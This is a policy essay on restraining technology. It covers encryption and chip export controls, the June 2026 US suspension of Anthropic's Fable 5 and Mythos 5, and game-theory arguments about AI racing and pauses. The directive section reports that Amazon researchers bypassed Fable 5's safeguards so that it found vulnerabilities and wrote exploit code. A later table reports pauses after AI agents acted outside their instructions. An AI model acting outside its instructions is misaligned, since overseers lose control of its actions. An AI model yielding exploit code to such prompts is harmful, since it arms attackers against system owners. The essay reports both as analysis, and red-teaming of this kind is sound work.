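In the early 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules. Encryption software scrambles a message with a secret number called a key, and a key of n bits has 2^n possible values. Companies could generally export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tried a million keys a second could test them all in under 13 days. Customers in the United States could use 128-bit keys, which have about 300 trillion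 trillion times as many possible values.

The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. His supporters printed the program's source code as a book, which people could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Companies outside the United States also wrote strong encryption. The US government dropped most of its export restrictions on encryption in 2000.

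The controls affected the deployment of encryption for several years but did not stop its development. Netscape, then the leading web browser, came in an American version with strong encryption and an export version with weak encryption, which many people abroad used. Some websites still supported the old export keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit them.

| Controlled item | How hard it was to copy | Other suppliers |
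|---|---|---|
| Textile machinery | A skilled mechanic could rebuild it | Few at first, then many |
| Encryption software | Anyone could copy it at no cost | Programmers in many countries |
| CFCs | Any country with a chemical industry could make them | A few large producers had most of the market |
| Advanced AI chips | Very hard, even for a rich state | Very few companies |
| A trained AI model | Easy for anyone who obtains the file | A handful of developers |

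### Trade law as a protection for technology

Trade agreements can also limit a government's power to restrain a technology. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for several years after 1998. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles disputes over trade rules. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that Europe had caused undue delay in its approvals. It also ruled against six European countries for imposing bans without properly assessing the risk.

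The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe, and it left Europe free to require approval before sale. Europe approved more crops for import, but a 2015 law let EU member states ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and European farmers still grow very few modified crops. Trade law can make it costly for a government to delay approval without evidence, but it could not create European demand for the crops.

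Newer agreements protect software. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of letting the program be imported, sold or used. A regulator or court can still demand the code for a specific investigation. A law that made every AI developer hand over its source code before launch might therefore break the agreement, but an order to disclose it after an accident probably would not.

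The clause does not make clear whether source code includes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. It does not stop a government from asking for safety test results. Political support for such clauses has weakened. In 2023 the United States stopped promoting them in WTO negotiations, partly to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

### Why governments control chips

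Few companies can make the advanced chips frontier developers need. Nvidia designs most of these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's best ones, using machines that print extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced of these machines. Two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all the fast memory the chips need.

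The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Its rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, including those made by TSMC. The Netherlands and Japan have also restricted exports of chipmaking machines, so the controls rely on cooperation between governments even though there is no treaty.

A 2023 version of the rules gives each chip a performance score:

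score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. A chip that scores 4,800 or more generally needs a licence for export to China, and some weaker chips need one too. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers with a score of about 2,400, but its fast memory made it useful for running models. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well, then relaxed that requirement within months.

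In January 2026 the Commerce Department eased the rules further. It had previously presumed it would refuse licences, but it agreed to consider them case by case for chips with scores below 21,000 and limited memory speed, including Nvidia's H200. Exports of a chip to China could not exceed half the amount sold to American customers, and the government would collect 25% of the value through a tariff. These changes show that a single state can loosen its controls as quickly as it tightens them, especially when its own companies want the sales.

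### Smuggling and Chinese progress

Smugglers have moved chips to China through front companies and third countries. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies have also rented chips in foreign data centres, because the rules have mainly controlled where chips go, not who uses them over the internet.

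The controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind the frontier. DeepSeek trained the model behind its early 2025 breakthrough on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. Better training methods partly made up for the weaker hardware. Anthropic's newest model later alarmed the US government by finding certain software flaws, and in June 2026 Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws. Kimi K2.7 may not match Anthropic's model on other tasks, but the best Chinese models trail the American ones by months rather than years.

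China might be further ahead in AI without the export controls. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his main problem was the supply of advanced chips, not money. An American official told Congress in 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells millions. But the controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips, which could make future controls less effective.

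Chip export controls are partial evidence against the inevitability argument. They have made frontier AI harder to develop in China, but the states that imposed them were trying to keep a lead, and nobody has used them to slow American developers.

### The directive of June 2026

The United States has applied export controls to an American developer's models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse.

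Amazon researchers then got round some of those safeguards with prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with US officials on Friday, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch only days earlier.

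The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Export law allows this because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to it.

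Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models remained available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

Anthropic obeyed but objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the government had shown it only a narrow weakness, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that no developer could make safeguards perfect. Applying the same standard to everyone, the company wrote, would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a fair and transparent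 process.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred executives, from companies including Google, Adobe and Zoom, also objected to the ban. They asked the government to lift it because it took the best tools away from people defending computer systems. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that export controls were "very poorly suited" to the purpose because they also cut off allies. The directive did not cover OpenAI's models, although Anthropic said they had the same abilities.

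Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, which led some people to suspect a political motive. The administration said the directive was unrelated to that dispute.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | Commerce issues the directive and Anthropic shuts the models off |
| June 14 | More than a hundred executives ask the government to lift the ban |
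| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the controls in a letter to Anthropic, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier stops more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the code exploiting one of them.

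Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, quickly report serious weaknesses in its safeguards, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

This episode shows that a government can take a leading AI product off the market despite its value. One department did it in an evening, without a new law, against one of the most valuable private companies in the world. The product had been on sale for three days. Customers' complaints may have shortened the ban, but Anthropic also had to change the product before the controls ended.

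The episode is much weaker evidence about development. The directive did not require Anthropic to stop training models, and no published account reports that its research slowed. Barring foreign employees from the newest model could have hurt research if the restriction had lasted, since AI companies employ many researchers from abroad. But it lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half in the following quarter. Customers could also switch to competing models, which the ban left on sale.

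### What an AI agreement would need

An agreement on frontier AI that penalizes non-members could borrow much of its structure from the Montreal Protocol, but it would cover a different kind of product.

| | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What members could withhold | The chemicals and products containing them | Chips, chipmaking machines, rented compute and access to models |
| What inspectors would count | Tonnes made, imported and exported | Chips, and the operations used in training |
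| How they might catch cheating | Measurements of the air | Chip records, electricity use, inspections and informants |
| What producers could sell instead | More profitable substitutes | Existing models, or AI for narrower tasks |

Members of an agreement could refuse to sell chips to non-members and stop non-members' developers from selling models to members' citizens. They could not realistically ban everything that non-members made with AI, because customs officers cannot tell how a circuit board was cleaned, and it would be even harder for them to tell which model wrote a piece of software.

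The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would matter most at the start because together they control the supply of chips, chipmaking machines and memory. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, which could prevent it from signing a treaty. One possible solution is an exception like the Montreal Protocol's for non-members that follow the rules.

China would also have to join, or at least follow the rules, because it has strong developers and is building its own chip industry. Threatening to withhold chips would have limited effect, since export controls already make it hard for China to buy the best ones. Members would have more leverage if they offered to relax those controls in return for inspections, much as the Montreal Protocol offered developing countries money and time. A separate difficulty is that China and the United States might each refuse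 a limit for fear that the other would cheat.

Developers have less reason to support such an agreement than DuPont had to support a limit on CFCs. They expect their next models to earn more than the current ones, so a limit would take away their most valuable future product. A company falling behind might still welcome a limit that stopped its rivals from pulling further ahead.

Counting would start with the amount of computation in a training run:

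operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed. The training run would take about 3 × 10^26 operations. A site that size would be hard to hide because it would use so much electricity. A secret site with 1,000 of the same chips would need almost 25 years for the same run. But the 140,000 chips that smugglers may have brought into China in 2024 could finish it in about two months if they were equally fast and one developer had them all in one place.

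Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing, because a data centre can use the same chips to train a model or to answer customers. They could ask for records of large training runs and compare them with the chips' electricity use. Chips could also carry hardware that reports their location, though owners might tamper with it, and governments might not trust a device that a rival had designed.

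Any fixed limit would weaken as training methods improved. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, after three years the run would need one twenty-seventh as much. The secret site with 1,000 chips could then finish in 333 days instead of 25 years. Members would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

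## Whether rivals cancel out one developer's restraint

Premise 3 of the inevitability argument is that one developer's restraint makes no difference because another will build the same thing. Whether this is true of frontier AI depends on what rivals gain by racing, how far behind they are, and how much of their progress comes from copying the leader.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose whether to go slowly or race. If both go slowly, they have time to make their models safe and both do well. If only one races, it wins most of the customers.

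| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| A races | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 10 by racing and 8 by going slowly. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 2 by going slowly. A does better by racing in both cases, and B is in the same position. Both therefore race and get 5, although each would get 8 if both went slowly. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

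Now suppose racing costs an extra 4, perhaps because of a fine or a higher insurance premium. If both developers have to pay it, racing alone brings 6 instead of 10, and racing against a racing rival brings 1 instead of 5. Each developer now does better by going slowly, whatever the other does, so both slow down and get 8 each. If only A has to pay, A still slows down but B races, so B gets 10 and A gets 2.

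A smaller penalty can be enough if the developers trust each other. With a penalty of 2.5 on both for racing, a developer whose rival goes slowly gets 7.5 by racing and 8 by going slowly. If its rival races, it gets 2.5 by racing and 2 by going slowly. Each developer then does best by copying the other, so both will go slowly if each expects the other to.

It therefore matters which developers a mechanism covers. American law can apply to every developer that works or sells in the United States, but it has little power over a Chinese developer that serves only Chinese customers.

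Developers also face this choice more than once, so one can punish another for racing. Suppose each goes slowly until the other races, and then races in every later round. Let w be the chance that each round is followed by another. Going slowly throughout is worth 8/(1 − w), while racing now is worth 10 + 5w/(1 − w), so going slowly is at least as good when w is 0.4 or more. If a developer could race for two rounds before its rival noticed, w would have to be at least 0.63 for going slowly to be as good.

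Outside evaluators could therefore make restraint easier to sustain by revealing sooner who is racing. But if developers think the winner of the current round will dominate the industry permanently, they will give future rounds almost no weight (w is close to zero), and the threat of later punishment won't deter them.

### Stopping first to see who follows

A developer could also stop on its own and resume if nobody joined it. Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a leading company halt its work on making models more capable and move those staff to safety research and products. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, then work with other companies and countries on a common definition.

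In the game, if A stops for one round while B races, A gets 2 instead of 5, a loss of 3. If B then joins, A gets 8 instead of 5 in every later round, a gain of 3 each time. With ten later rounds, stopping is worthwhile for A if the chance that B joins is above 10%. This assumes that A can resume where it left off if B keeps racing. If one round of racing gave B a lasting advantage, the chance that B joins would have to be higher.

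Irving sees a practical problem with getting companies to promise conditional pauses. Companies would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether a rival had really stopped, and they rarely act on such evidence.

Irving was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against asking companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Alexander as arguing that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so the companies most concerned about safety should also prepare to do without one. In a later reply, quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his second choice is a pause among those companies, which need a lead over everyone else to have time for it.

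The programmer Vitalik Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is functionally the same as racing to dominate, since it also means building powerful AI quickly because "we are the good guys". The game supports part of his objection, because if both developers believe they are the good guys, both race and get 5.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, argues that caution sets a company back, so only a company with a lead can be cautious. He says that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect his views. His argument depends on the leaders keeping their lead until they need it. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spare by then.

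### What developers did in 2026

The best evidence for premise 3 is Anthropic's decision to drop a unilateral commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models, but the version released on February 24 does not. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company's main reason was a collective action problem: the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do, and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

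A player in the game above reasons this way. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that from then on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent".

Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some of their work later in the year.

| When in 2026 | What the company did | What it held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed around September | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training | Development | AI agents had acted outside their instructions |
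| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Deployment | The model fell short in alignment tests |
| November | Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks | Development | Time to improve security and alignment |

The training pauses that followed security incidents show that a developer will stop some work when something has gone wrong, even in a race. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies involved asked METR, an independent evaluation group, to review what had happened. It also quotes the AI commentator Roon, who hoped the companies would act "proactively" next time.

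OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved the model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited a few weeks longer for a new model while OpenAI's research continued.

Anthropic's delay of its next model is the most direct evidence against premise 3, because no incident forced it. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

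Anthropic had also delayed some general releases of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improved. In recent months it moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others are now following. This may set the company back more than the delays, because those people would otherwise have been improving its products.

### What Amodei proposes

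The delay came with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which Amodei (2026) asks Congress to slow the whole industry but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever ceased to believe that powerful AI can be built safely.

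Amodei thus rejects a general halt but also rejects the idea that nobody can change the speed. He proposes a law with five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
- Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
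- The government would help to set the pace of frontier AI as a whole.

The government could also block a release, or training inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants developers to remain liable under existing law even if they follow the new rules, and he opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas.

The speed limit is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a developer could not use it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a voluntary version of this rule, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the 14 days could be extended.

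Each wait has little effect because the previous model is only slightly worse, but the waits add up over several generations of models. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put the rule into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

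Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the group's own estimates for two earlier milestones.

| Restraint | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months later (60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

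Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every new model. For the 14-day estimates, Lifland also assumes that the leading developer follows the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. The figures are forecasts of technologies that do not exist yet, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. They are more reliable as evidence that a rule that leaves older models in use slows research without stopping it.

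Anthropic accepts 14 days on its own but proposes 60 to 90 days if its American rivals have to do the same, which fits the two-developer game.

### The sceptics and the replies

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait absurdly short. If six more generations of models led to an AI that Anthropic could no longer control, the waits would add only 84 days. Häggström also criticises Amodei for making the longer wait depend on what competitors do.

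The steps are also easy to reverse. No law requires them, Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment, and the company had already dropped one commitment in February.

Others see a commercial motive for slowing down. *AI巨头放缓先进模型开发“虚与实* (杜, September 2026) argues that a slowdown saves money on training at a time when each increase in spending brings smaller gains. It could also excuse slower growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by 56% in May but by less than 20% in July, and the company was preparing to sell shares. 杜 adds that a company looks weak if it slows down alone, but responsible if others slow down with it.

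This explanation fits the September statements better than the November delay, which Anthropic announced 11 days after its shares began trading. A pause may also save less money than 杜 suggests, because Anthropic must still pay for the huge amounts of compute it has committed to buy, though it can use spare chips to serve customers.

Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the delay. Investors evidently did not expect it to do much damage. They may have liked the extra care, or thought little would change.

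A rough calculation suggests why they were calm. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If the next model added the same amount each quarter, a six-week delay would postpone about $2.5 billion of revenue, less than 0.2% of the company's $1.5 trillion value. Anthropic would lose more if customers moved to a rival and stayed there.

In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee would probably expose it. A third cited the staff who had changed jobs as evidence that Anthropic was making a real sacrifice.

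Anthropic is postponing one stage of its work while the rest of its research continues, so the delay slows progress less than its length suggests. Lifland's group estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Hours after Amodei published an essay in November, OpenAI's leaders published their own, which proposed shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI may become. Lotz writes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

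OpenAI also influenced Anthropic. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic says that in the summer OpenAI was already assessing the risks of internal training and use.

Amodei calls this a race to the top, in which companies copy one another's good practices to attract staff and customers. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. OpenAI's promise is some evidence that this works for evaluators, which slow a company only a little, but nobody has yet shown that it works for a long delay.

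### The size of the lead

When the leading developer pauses, a rival cancels out only the part of the delay that exceeds the developer's lead. Suppose the leader would have built a model in January, and its nearest rival would build an equally capable one in April. If the leader pauses for six weeks, the world gets that model six weeks later. If the leader pauses for six months, the world gets an equally capable model from the rival in April, three months later than it otherwise would have.

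Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that they rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. These estimates also roughly apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the best of them are Chinese.

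| Lead | Six weeks as a share of it |
|---|---|
| 3 months (a nearby American rival) | 46% |
| 6 months (Chinese developers, lower estimate) | 23% |
| 9 months (Chinese developers, middle estimate) | 15% |
| 12 months (Chinese developers, upper estimate) | 12% |

The best current estimate seems to be that Chinese developers are six to nine months behind, so the delay equals about 15% to 23% of that lead. Both sources give figures near the upper end of the gap, so the actual gap could be smaller and the delay a larger share of it. Anthropic will still keep much of its lead if its other research continues.

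Test scores are less consistent. In October, the state-run newspaper China Daily put the performance gap between US and Chinese models at about 3%, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In December, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reported a much larger gap on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 62, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

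Artificial Analysis had changed its index in late October, adding more software engineering, scientific research and private test questions. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one, so the drop doesn't mean that Chinese developers suddenly slowed down. 祁 thinks the old tests missed a gap that the new ones expose, which is plausible because the new tests are closer to the long tasks that developers now compete on. But nobody can convert 18 points into months without knowing how quickly scores rise.

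American developers are much closer to each other. OpenAI and Google are three points behind Anthropic, so a long pause by Anthropic alone would mostly change which company was in front. If OpenAI and Google slowed down too, the nearest rivals would be Chinese developers, who would take longer to catch up.

### Whether followers would keep their pace

These calculations assume that followers continue at the same speed when the leader stops. They might slow down, because they save time by learning from the leader. One way they do this is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. 祁 lists distillation among the much-discussed reasons for the changing gap between Chinese and American models, and says American companies are now trying to stop their models' abilities from spreading this way. Ahmed lists this crackdown and export controls among the pressures on Chinese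 developers.

A follower that depends heavily on the leader's newest model will slow down when there is no newer model to learn from, for example if the leader stops completely with a nine-month lead.

| Follower's speed while the leader is stopped | Lead left after six weeks | Time until the follower catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of normal | 33 weeks | 9 months |
| 50% of normal | 36 weeks | 18 months |
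| 25% of normal | 37.5 weeks | 36 months |

No one has measured which row is closest to the truth, and the 2026 pauses were too short and partial to show it. Preventing distillation slows followers today, but it also pushes them to develop their own methods, which would make them less dependent on the leader if it later stopped.

There are good reasons to expect followers to keep going. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. With so many, the failure of one Chinese company would make little difference. 杜 notes that Chinese developers are raising large sums, and that Google and Meta can pay for new models from their other businesses. The day before Amodei's November essay, Google DeepMind attributed the progress of its latest Gemini model to AI's ability to improve itself.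 A pause could speed up a follower if customers, investors or researchers moved to it from the company that had stopped.

American developers would also have to agree on what slowing down means. Sam Altman recently explained three proposals for pacing AI to OpenAI's staff, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that getting every frontier developer to accept the same one will be hard. Constantin reports that Amodei wants an exemption from US antitrust law so that companies can coordinate. A law that applied to all these companies would make an agreement unnecessary, much like the penalty on both developers in the game.

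Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answers the objection about China by arguing that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Amodei supports three bills in Congress to that end. This is a good answer if the delay lasts weeks or a few months.

It is less convincing for the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. With a nine-month lead, American developers could stop for a year without falling behind only if Chinese developers slowed to three-quarters of their normal speed. A two-year stop would require them to slow to less than two-fifths. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore wants the United States to pause soon and try to negotiate a deal with China. If China refused, Lifland would have American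 developers resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.
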